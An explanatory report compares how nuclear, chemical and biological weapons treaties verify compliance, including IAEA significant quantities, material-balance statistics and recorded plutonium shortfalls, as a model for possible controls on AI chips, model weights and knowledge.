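# Counting fissile material, banning by purpose, and which approach fits AI chips, model weights and knowledge

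## What the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties control

Three treaties contain most of the international law against weapons of mass destruction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons for every state that joins. All three treaties cover dual-use materials, meaning materials that can be used for both permitted and prohibited ends. Power stations run on uranium, vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes, and many industrial chemicals are poisonous. Nuclear inspectors measure material and compare the result with accounting records. Under the chemical and biological treaties, by contrast, whether a substance is legal depends on what the holder intends to do with it, and the CWC also lists chemicals for inspectors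 to check.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other member undertakes in Article II not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices". That last phrase extends the ban to devices meant for peaceful uses, such as digging canals and harbours, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to do with nuclear explosions.

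Article IV leaves all members free to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Because a civil programme can supply a military one, Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Separate agreements with the IAEA set out the details. Their template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, from the stage at which it is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. The five nuclear-weapon states have much looser arrangements, in which each offers a list of facilities and the IAEA chooses from it.

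The two materials that matter most are uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classes uranium as low enriched below 20 per cent uranium-235 and high enriched at 20 per cent or more. Fuel for power reactors usually contains 3 to 5 per cent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature but forms inside reactor fuel as the reactor runs. The glossary classes high enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium as "direct use" material, because a weapon-maker would not have to enrich or transmute it first.

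The National Research Council's *Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a chapter in a study of how to monitor weapons, explains why nuclear-explosive material is worth counting. Nature supplies no significant quantity of it and all of it is hard to produce, so acquiring it is the limiting step for any state or group that wants a bomb. The size of a stock also roughly determines how many weapons its owner could build. An inspector who knows where the material is therefore knows a good deal about where weapons could come from. Few other dangerous technologies depend on an ingredient that is so hard to get and so closely tied to the number of weapons it can produce.

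### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every member. Each state agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it already owns, along with the plants that made them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals by interfering with the chemistry of their bodies. It defines a precursor as any reactant used at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. Read literally, these definitions cover a large part of the chemical industry. The drafters could not ban everything the definitions cover, so the Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity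 that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

The inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It shares the work with a National Authority, a government office that each member must designate. The British chemical-weapons scholar Perry Robinson described this division of labour to a parliamentary committee in 2000, in *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*. Members had to declare industrial data to the OPCW on 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals on the treaty's lists, and accept routine inspections of that data. The National Authorities had to make sure that nobody misused the "myriad" other toxic chemicals, known or still to be discovered. Perry Robinson thought that the British authority was taking that job seriously and that no other country's efforts matched Britain's.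 The lists have changed since then, but the treaty itself sets the division of labour.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. According to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), it has 189 member states. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified.

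The BWC covers biological agents and toxins. Biological agents here are disease-causing organisms such as bacteria, viruses and fungi. Toxins are poisons that come from animals, plants or microbes, or similar synthetic substances. Unlike agents, toxins do not multiply, so they behave more like chemicals, and the CWC covers them too. The BWC's rule also depends on purpose, since members may not hold agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

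The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body like the IAEA or the OPCW, according to a background document by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit is a secretariat in UNODA's Geneva office, and a 2022 decision increased its staff from three to four. Members are supposed to file a yearly report on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports filed for any year was 113, so even in that year about 40 per cent of members filed nothing.

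A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Cuba asked for consultations in 1997, alleging that the United States had caused an infestation of thrips, a crop-eating insect, as an act of biological warfare. Members met, with Britain as chair, and reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion. Perry Robinson counted this as a success because the meeting took place and Cuba declared itself satisfied. That is a generous standard, but it may be the right one for a treaty that lets members discuss an allegation without giving them a way to verify it.

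Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to add verification for three decades. In 1994 they opened negotiations on a protocol that might include it, but they never adopted one. In 2022 they set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. CBW Events (2026), a specialist monitoring service, reported that by the group's August 2026 session it had spent 50 working days on substantive matters and had ten left. When the group's December session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

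### Object, list or purpose

Anyone who drafts a rule about a dangerous thing can draw the line in three ways.

A rule can name an object and a quantity. The IAEA, for example, plans its inspections around amounts such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. An inspector can determine whether a store holds that much by measuring it, without judging anyone's intent, and the result does not depend on the country or its government. For such a rule to work, the object has to be scarce, measurable and closely tied to the harm. A weight limit on bacteria would be a weak rule, since a small culture can grow into a large one within days.

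A rule can instead list particular items. Lists suit customs officers and company lawyers, who need to know whether a given drum of chemical needs a declaration. But if a chemist discovers a new poison, the list does not cover it until the treaty's members agree on an amendment.

The third kind of rule bans by purpose. Perry Robinson gave two reasons why the negotiators of the CWC copied this approach from the BWC. Many chemicals are equally useful in war and peace, so banning them outright would have harmed industries on which people depend. And a treaty that merely listed substances would have been limited to the technology of its day, whereas a purpose rule covers agents that nobody has invented yet. A purpose rule can also allow one use of a substance and ban another, so police may use tear gas against a riot but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. Compliance is hard to verify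 because testing a sample can't show what someone intends to do with it. An inspector has to infer intent from circumstances, such as whether the amount stored makes sense for the declared use.

Actual treaties usually mix these approaches. Article II of the NPT bans an object, the nuclear explosive device, and sets no quantity threshold because even one is forbidden. The ban applies even if the device is meant for a peaceful purpose such as digging a canal. But the treaty does not forbid all military uses of nuclear material. A non-nuclear-weapon state may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA and promises that none of the material will go into an explosive.

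### What is illegal and what inspectors look at

It seems that a drafter can use both the nuclear approach of counting material and the chemical and biological approach of asking about purpose, because the two do different jobs. A prohibition defines what is illegal. Verification lets other states find out whether anyone has broken the prohibition, and inspectors may examine something other than what the treaty bans.

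The NPT's ban is in Article II and its provisions for checking are in Article III. The treaty makes no amount of plutonium illegal, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may own far more than 8 kilograms as long as the IAEA can account for it. Inspectors use 8 kilograms, called a significant quantity, as a planning figure. It is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA's template gives the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion, which is the removal of declared material from peaceful use. The main tool is material accountancy, which means keeping measured books and comparing them with what is physically present. The technical result is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a paper on the concepts behind safeguards, describe the system as "essentially a verification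 system".

The separation is not complete, because an accounting failure has legal consequences of its own. A state that hides material from inspectors breaks its safeguards agreement even if it never builds anything. The IAEA does not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone wanted one. Diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown", so a state cannot defend itself by refusing to say where the material went. If the IAEA finds that it is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", its Board of Governors may report the state, ultimately to the Security Council. But these safeguards duties exist to protect the ban in Article II, and would have little point without it.

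The CWC makes the same division with different materials. It prohibits chemical weapons by purpose, under the general-purpose criterion, and uses lists, called Schedules, for verification. The Schedules contain the toxic chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures", in the words of the Convention's definition. A poison on no list is therefore still a chemical weapon if somebody makes it for war, and a factory may lawfully produce many of the listed chemicals for ordinary customers.

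The chemical weapons ban covers every toxic chemical. Routine inspection concentrates on the listed ones and also takes in many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but it does not cover everything the ban does. Perry Robinson warned that in a crisis the OPCW might turn out to have an inspectorate "blind to chemicals not expressly on its control lists". He compared it to the IAEA before the 1991 Gulf War, when the agency concentrated on the material that states had declared and missed a secret programme in Iraq. Whenever inspectors check less than the ban covers, a violator will prefer the part they do not check.

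The BWC is the extreme case, with a prohibition as broad as the CWC's but no routine inspections. The ban is sound, but other states have to rely on intelligence services, defectors and luck to learn whether anyone is breaking it. The treaty therefore seems to be only half a system, which suggests that purpose rules and counting are not really alternatives.

### AI chips, model weights and knowledge

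An AI treaty could try to control chips, model weights or technical knowledge. Training a modern AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which repeatedly adjust a huge set of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The processing power involved is called compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the count of arithmetic steps, and often express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. The finished numbers are the model weights, which are stored in a file and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, which means using it for new questions and tasks. Training and running a model both depend on technical knowledge, which includes published methods, private code and the experience of the people who do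 the work. A control that suits one of the three may be useless for another, because a chip is a manufactured object that can only be in one place at a time, while a file of weights can quickly be copied to many places and knowledge moves whenever an engineer changes jobs. For each of the three, negotiators would have to decide what to forbid, whether by quantity, by list or by purpose, and what an inspector could examine to detect violations.

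## Significant quantities and the nuclear material balance

Under paragraph 28 of the IAEA's template agreement, the purpose of safeguards is to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, whether to nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", and to deter it "by the risk of early detection". The paragraph doesn't specify how many kilograms are significant, how soon inspectors must detect a diversion or how high the risk of detection has to be, and nobody can plan an inspection without settling those points.

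Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the IAEA referred the choice of figures to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. After several years of work, the panel proposed values in 1977 for the significant quantity (SQ), the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm. The panel described these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. They have never been treaty requirements, but the main quantities in the IAEA's 2022 glossary are the ones it was using in 1980.

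### How much material and how much time

The quantities and conversion times below are in the current IAEA glossary. The detection goals are in the 2001 edition, which Cochran reproduces.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to convert it into weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium outside irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
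| High enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. In reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, 75 kg of uranium-235 is spread through almost two tonnes of uranium. The glossary gives the equivalent for natural uranium as 10 tonnes.

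According to the glossary, an SQ includes the material that a weapon-maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture, so it refers to the amount taken from a civil plant rather than the amount in a finished device. The glossary also distinguishes an SQ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, so the IAEA sets a larger quantity and a longer time for it.

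The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes and has built all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. In principle, inspectors should discover a loss in about the time conversion takes, so that other governments learn of it before the state has a bomb.

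Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal but did not see why the matching goal was a month. Cochran also thought both periods were far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff could not even write a report for its Board of Governors in that time. Inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency was short of money and member states resisted. The IAEA may also allow more time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material, and it now writes a separate inspection plan for each state. Those plans still use the SQ, for example by setting a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

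### Closing the balance

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accountancy the "fundamental safeguards measure", with seals and cameras complementing it. The handbook compares the work to financial accounting and stock control but warns of "vast differences". One obvious difference is that a bank clerk can count banknotes exactly, whereas a plant operator has to measure the plutonium in a tank, and every measurement has some error.

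Each account covers one material balance area, usually part of a plant, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can establish the stock inside when necessary. Under the IAEA's template, the area's boundaries should take into account how accurately the operator can close the balance. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

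From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the nuclear material in the area. At a processing plant this generally requires a shutdown. The interval between two inventories is the material balance period, and at the end of it the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The book inventory is the amount of material that ought to be there: the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. "Receipts" and "shipments" here cover every recorded increase and decrease, including measured waste and radioactive decay, which matters because plutonium-241 has a half-life of only about 14 years. An area that starts with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg has a book inventory of 130 kg. If the operator measures 127 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. A positive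 MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. Honest plants report both, because measurements can be too high or too low.

The operator keeps these records, and a national authority reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against their own measurements. Inspectors need independent measurements because an operator could falsify the figures to produce a MUF of zero. They test whether the MUF is larger than measurement error can explain, and whether the operator's declared values match what they find in the containers.

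### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Balances are simplest at what the IAEA calls item facilities, such as most reactors and the stores that hold their fuel. The nuclear material stays inside fuel assemblies, which are sealed bundles of fuel rods, or in other containers that nobody opens on site. Inspectors count the items, check their identities and seals, and measure radiation to confirm that the contents are genuine. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. If it isn't, someone has made a mistake or an item is missing, and the IAEA investigates.

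Inspectors do not have to measure every item. The glossary gives a formula for the number to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items, β is the acceptable probability of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items someone must empty to obtain one SQ. In a store with 100 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, someone would have to empty eight cans to collect the 8 kg that make up one SQ, so D is 8. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one emptied can, β is 0.1 and the inspector has to check 26 cans. A 50 per cent chance requires checking nine cans, and a 20 per cent chance requires three. The IAEA uses these three probabilities as its high, medium and low levels of verification.

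The formula assumes that inspectors will notice if material is missing from a can they select. This is easy when the can is empty but harder when only a small part of the contents is gone, so inspection plans divide the sample among several methods, from quick radiation checks to precise laboratory analysis.

Nuclear material is much harder to account for at bulk handling facilities, which include enrichment plants, fuel fabrication plants and reprocessing plants (which chemically separate plutonium from used reactor fuel). The material is a gas, a powder or a solution, and it has no serial number. To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, the operator measures the solution's volume or weight, takes a sample and has a laboratory determine the concentration. An error at any of these stages affects the result. Some material also sticks to pipes and equipment or leaves with the waste. The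 IAEA therefore expects a non-zero MUF at such plants, and its statisticians have to judge whether a particular figure is too large to be an error.

The glossary lists the error the IAEA expects when a plant closes its balance, based on operating experience in the 1970s. The standard error is 0.2 per cent of the material at an enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plant making plutonium fuel and 1 per cent at a plant separating plutonium. It is 4 per cent for stores of scrap and 25 per cent for stores of waste.

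### False alarms and missed losses

A standard error is the typical gap between a measured value and the true one. The IAEA combines the errors in the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock into a standard error for the whole balance, written σ. If nothing is missing, the MUF should fall within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time and within two σ about 95 per cent of the time.

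The IAEA then has to choose an alarm level, a value of MUF above which it will investigate. A low level will often trigger alarms for honest operators, while a high one will let real losses pass as measurement error. If errors follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, an alarm level of 1.645 σ gives false alarms in 5 per cent of balances with no loss.

That level does not reliably catch a loss of 1.645 σ. When the true loss is exactly at the alarm level, measurement error pushes the observed MUF below it half the time, so the chance of detection is only 50 per cent. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the true loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 σ. Adding the two margins gives the usual rule:

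loss detectable with 95 per cent probability = 3.29 × σ

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains that the IAEA once used this formula to calculate how much missing material a plant's accounts could realistically detect. Where that amount was larger than one SQ, the agency adopted it as a relaxed goal. The IAEA's 1991 inspection criteria left out the relaxed goal. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, though it did not make the measurements more accurate. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspected that it could also be a way of concealing how poor the accounts were.

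Lyman also disputed the false-alarm rate, which the expert panel had settled on in the 1970s as 5 per cent, with detection probabilities of 90 to 95 per cent. He argued that the public had accepted more false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in return for better security, and that plutonium deserved at least as much caution. By contrast, the IAEA generally chooses a low rate to limit the false anomalies that staff have to investigate, and its glossary gives 1 per cent as an example. Lowering the rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the multiplier from 3.29 to about 3.97, so a loss has to be a fifth larger for inspectors to have the same chance of detecting it.

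The airport comparison seems to make Lyman's case look a little stronger than it is. A passenger who sets off a metal detector loses a few minutes, while an operator who has to explain a MUF may have to stop the plant and clean it out. But there is no technical reason to prefer a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to one of 5 or 10, and it is fair to ask member states which kind of error they prefer.

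### A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year

Measurement error becomes a problem at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, closes its balance annually and achieves the expected standard error of 1 per cent, that error amounts to 80 kg of plutonium.

- One standard error is 1 per cent of 8,000 kg, or 80 kg.
- The alarm level for 5 per cent false alarms is 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg.
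- The loss that inspectors would detect with 95 per cent probability is 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg.

That detectable loss is about 33 SQ. If one SQ (8 kg) disappeared, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nothing had disappeared. With the stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg, or 40 SQ.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation in 1990 for a similar real plant, Rokkasho in Japan, which was to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. According to Lyman, Miller arrived at 246 kg, more than 30 SQ.

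One remedy is to close the balance more often, such as every month. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. That is a large improvement, though still nearly three SQ. If 8 kg went missing in one month, the monthly test would raise an alarm about one time in three. That chance of detection is far below 95 per cent, but it may well deter a government that would be ruined by discovery.

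Monthly testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a plant with twelve independent balances a year has a 46 per cent chance of at least one. The 22 kg figure is somewhat too low, because it counts only the error in measuring what flows through the plant. The operator must also measure the stock inside the plant at the start and end of each month, which adds further error.

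### Why monthly errors are often not independent

Monthly balances deliver their full benefit only if the errors in different months are independent. Random errors are independent, so readings that are too high tend to cancel out readings that are too low. If all the errors were random, the standard error for the year would be about 23 kg, which is 6.7 kg multiplied by the square root of twelve. The smallest loss that the annual total would reveal with 95 per cent probability would then be about 76 kg instead of 263 kg.

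Systematic errors do not cancel when measurements are repeated. If a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent too high in January, it will still read 1 per cent too high in December unless somebody recalibrates it. If the whole error were systematic, the twelve monthly errors of 6.7 kg would add up to 80 kg, and the year's accounts would be no better than with one balance. The glossary therefore treats random and systematic errors separately, and operators use reference standards to estimate the systematic part, though some of it always remains.

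Powder that settles in cracks and corners of the equipment creates a similar problem, because the operator may miss it at every inventory. Lyman describes how this "residual holdup" can produce a MUF that grows until workers dismantle and clean the equipment. An inspector who sees twelve small monthly losses in a row cannot tell from the books alone whether the plutonium is still in the plant.

Consecutive balances are also linked, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If the operator underestimates January's closing stock by 3 kg, January shows a false loss of 3 kg and February a false gain of 3 kg. These errors cancel out when the IAEA adds up the months, which is one reason it looks at the cumulative MUF as well as at each balance. The cumulative figure is also better for detecting what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, the removal of material in small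 amounts that eventually add up to an SQ. Monthly balances are better for detecting abrupt diversion, in which a whole SQ is removed at once. A large systematic error weakens the cumulative test more than the monthly one.

In *Safeguards Inventory and Process Monitoring Regulatory Comparison*, Cavaluzzi and Gibbs (2013) applied the accounting rules of the United States, Russia and China to models of three hypothetical plants over a range of sizes. One plant made low-enriched fuel, one made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, and one reprocessed used fuel. Detecting the loss of one SQ with 95 per cent probability and 5 per cent false alarms requires a standard error no greater than the SQ divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kg for plutonium. The modelled plants met that standard only at throughputs well below normal operating capacity.

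Cavaluzzi and Gibbs blamed the form of the rules as well as the instruments. Regulators in all three countries limited the permitted error, or in Russia's case the inventory difference itself, at least partly as a percentage of the material handled. A percentage limit permits a larger absolute error at a larger plant, while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs recommended fixed limits in kilograms. For faster detection, they preferred process monitoring to more frequent physical inventories, which they thought would disrupt production for too little gain. In process monitoring, the operator takes frequent and usually less precise measurements while the plant runs. Of the regulators they examined, only the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a measurable standard for it.

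The IAEA has a comparable method called near-real-time accountancy. The operator keeps running records for each item and vessel, and estimates how much material is in equipment whose contents cannot be measured directly. The agency can also station inspectors almost continuously at plants handling large amounts of plutonium. The accounts may miss a loss smaller than 263 kg, but seals, cameras and inspectors' observations may well catch it. The detection threshold still limits what inspectors can prove from the accounts, and real plants have recorded shortfalls of several SQ that took years to explain.

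### Are the significant quantities too large?

The calculations so far have assumed the IAEA's value of 8 kg for plutonium. In 1995 the NRDC argued that the IAEA's values for plutonium and high enriched uranium were too high by a factor of about eight. Cochran repeated the argument in 2005, calling the values technically indefensible. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs give the proposed values as 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for uranium-235 in high enriched uranium. The NRDC argued that a competent weapon-maker needs much less material than the IAEA assumes, and that the threshold should be even lower than the amount in one weapon because somebody could collect material from several places.

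Governments also use smaller quantities in their domestic rules. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, and attributes the difference to its assumptions about the adversary. In the regulations that Cavaluzzi and Gibbs compared, 2 kg of plutonium in its most attractive forms is enough to put part of a plant in the strictest category. But those rules exist mainly to prevent theft, and a government guarding its own plants chooses a number for different reasons than an international agency planning inspections in dozens of countries.

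In defence of the current values, Moore first points out that the IAEA has never defined an SQ as the minimum amount needed for a bomb, although people often describe it that way, including Cavaluzzi and Gibbs. The IAEA glossary defines it as an approximate amount that includes processing losses and is used to set inspection goals. On this reading, evidence that someone could build a weapon with less than 8 kg does not show that the IAEA has made a mistake.

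Losses can explain only part of the gap. If a weapon needed 1 kg, a weapon-maker would have to waste seven-eighths of the material to justify a threshold of 8 kg. Most of the disagreement seems to be about skill. The NRDC's estimates vary with the weapon-maker's technical ability, and a figure that suits a state's first attempt may be too high for a more capable state.

Moore's practical argument is stronger. Inspection frequency depends on the SQ, so cutting the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, and any change would set off a political dispute among the states that fund the agency. As a rough check, the table applies the earlier formulas to the store with 100 one-kilogram cans and to the plant handling 8,000 kg a year, assuming independent errors of 1 per cent.

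| Plutonium SQ | Cans to check for 90 per cent detection | Balances a year for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg (IAEA) | 26 | 33 |
| 4 kg (US Department of Energy) | 44 | 66 |
| 1 kg (NRDC proposal) | 90 | 263 |

At the store, halving the SQ increases the work by about two-thirds, and with the NRDC's value inspectors would have to check nearly every can. That would be expensive but possible. At the plant, halving the SQ doubles the number of balances, as Moore expects. But the plant cannot meet even the existing standard, because no operator will stop production 33 times a year for a full inventory. With an SQ of 1 kg, the plant would need a balance on most days, and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 13 false alarms a year.

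Reducing the SQ would therefore help most at stores and reactors, where inspectors can act on the new number. At large bulk plants, it would mainly make the official goal harder to reach unless measurements also improved. Moore does not claim that the present values are safe, and writes that if the SQ is so large that someone could divert enough for a weapon without detection, there is an arguable "hole" in the system, which the IAEA should recognise and keep under review. That seems right. The IAEA now uses a single number for both how much material might make a weapon and how much it has the resources to look for, and it would help to state the two separately.

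### What "purposes unknown" allows the IAEA to conclude

Suppose a balance fails the test and the operator cannot explain why. The IAEA now has reason to think plutonium is missing, but it has no evidence of where the plutonium went or what it is for. If paragraph 28 mentioned only nuclear weapons, the agency would have to show that a state was using the missing plutonium to build one.

The words "purposes unknown" let a missing quantity of material stand in for proof of intent. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, calls the phrase essential because inspectors are very unlikely to find an actual weapon and will at best find indications of weapons work. The committee that negotiated the template in the early 1970s knew this and wanted a standard of proof that the agency could meet in practice. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution usually has to prove what the accused meant to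 do.

However, Carlson argues that the Board of Governors cannot conclude that there must have been a diversion just because it does not know the purpose. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, such as plutonium stuck in the pipes, the IAEA has to investigate it seriously before concluding against the state.

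Even without proof of diversion, the Board can report a state under paragraph 19 because the IAEA cannot rule diversion out, which is much easier to establish than diversion itself. Carlson relies on a review that American participants in the negotiations prepared in 1984. According to the review, the drafters doubted that the agency would ever obtain clear proof, and they wanted the Board to be able to act if suspicion remained after it had used its other powers.

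Paragraph 19 gives the state some protection. The Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply reassurance. The drafters wanted to spare governments from accusations over trivial discrepancies. But a government that declines to explain itself gives the Board a further reason to act. Carlson argues that if a state blocks inspectors altogether, the Board can find it in breach without deciding whether it diverted anything.

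The definition of "diversion" has also been disputed. The IAEA's 2001 glossary described it, for states under comprehensive safeguards, as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson considered this too narrow because a state could avoid the charge by never declaring the material. Paragraph 19 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that the state should have declared but did not. The 2022 glossary also uses this wider wording, although a material balance can reveal only the loss of material that was once recorded.

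The Board has used its powers sparingly. Carlson counted six states that it had reported for non-compliance by 2022. The Board treated failures to declare nuclear material or activities by South Korea in 2004 and Egypt soon afterwards as very serious, but did not find either state in non-compliance. Carlson attributes these lapses to problems such as poor training and weak national regulators. In Carlson's account, when a state fails to declare something, the burden is on that state to satisfy the IAEA that the failure had nothing to do with diversion.

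The IAEA must still show that material is missing, or at least that it can no longer verify that none is. One missing can is enough to start the inquiry at a small store, but an operator with an unexplained MUF of 100 kg at the plant handling 8,000 kg a year can truthfully reply that the figure is below the alarm level and that measurement error could account for all of it.

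## What material accountancy misses

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) collects the main shortfalls that plutonium plants have reported, most of which Lyman had described in 2005. The table lists those at Japanese and British plants.

| Plant | Plutonium missing from the accounts | SQ | How long it went unresolved | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
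| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 69 kg by 1994 | 8.6 | Grew from 1988; under 10 kg by November 1996 | Powder stuck inside equipment |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg, revised to 59 kg in 2003 | 26, revised to 7 | Grew from 1977; 59 kg still open after the revision | Waste, fuel cladding and radioactive decay for 147 kg; no specific cause for the rest |
| Sellafield, Britain | 29.6 kg in a 2005 audit | 3.7 | Not known | The operator denied any unauthorised removal |
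| THORP reprocessing plant, Sellafield | 190 kg in 2004–05 | 24 | Eight months to the first warning, another month to find the cause | A leaking pipe |

### Shortfalls at plutonium plants

Soon after the Tokai fuel plant started up in 1988, plutonium powder began sticking to the insides of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle the material. The operator, a state corporation called PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on an instrument that could measure this residue without dismantling anything. The instrument had an error of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg on the 69 kg of plutonium that was missing. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the instrument's measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity (SQ).

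The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC refused. The dispute continued until 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the shortfall public. PNC then shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment. The IAEA had a one-month detection goal and knew about the discrepancy, but could not get it resolved until outsiders embarrassed the operator.

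The 206 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant was the difference between the estimated plutonium in the used fuel arriving at the plant and the plutonium that the plant had measured. Some gap is normal because the first figure is an estimate. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to fuel cladding, which left 59 kg. Kuperman and colleagues doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The original gap was nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had processed, which implies a total of about 7 tonnes. The remaining 59 kg is therefore a little under 1 per cent, within the error that the IAEA expects at such a plant. Measurement error is a plausible explanation, but the figures are also consistent with the loss of seven SQ.

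The Sellafield audit is harder to judge because it is unclear how much of the site the 29.6 kg shortfall covers. Lyman gave it as a figure for the whole site, but the 2014 paper he co-wrote attributes it to the site's fuel plant. A shortfall of that size would be much less surprising for the whole site, which also separates plutonium by the tonne.

A pipe at THORP had been leaking for months when British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran Sellafield, responded to the audit by calling the plant's accounting system the most advanced in the world. The pipe fed one of the two tanks in which the plant first measured incoming plutonium, so the plutonium escaped before anyone measured it. The only sign in the accounts was a growing gap between the amount of plutonium the fuel should have contained and the amount that reached the tanks.

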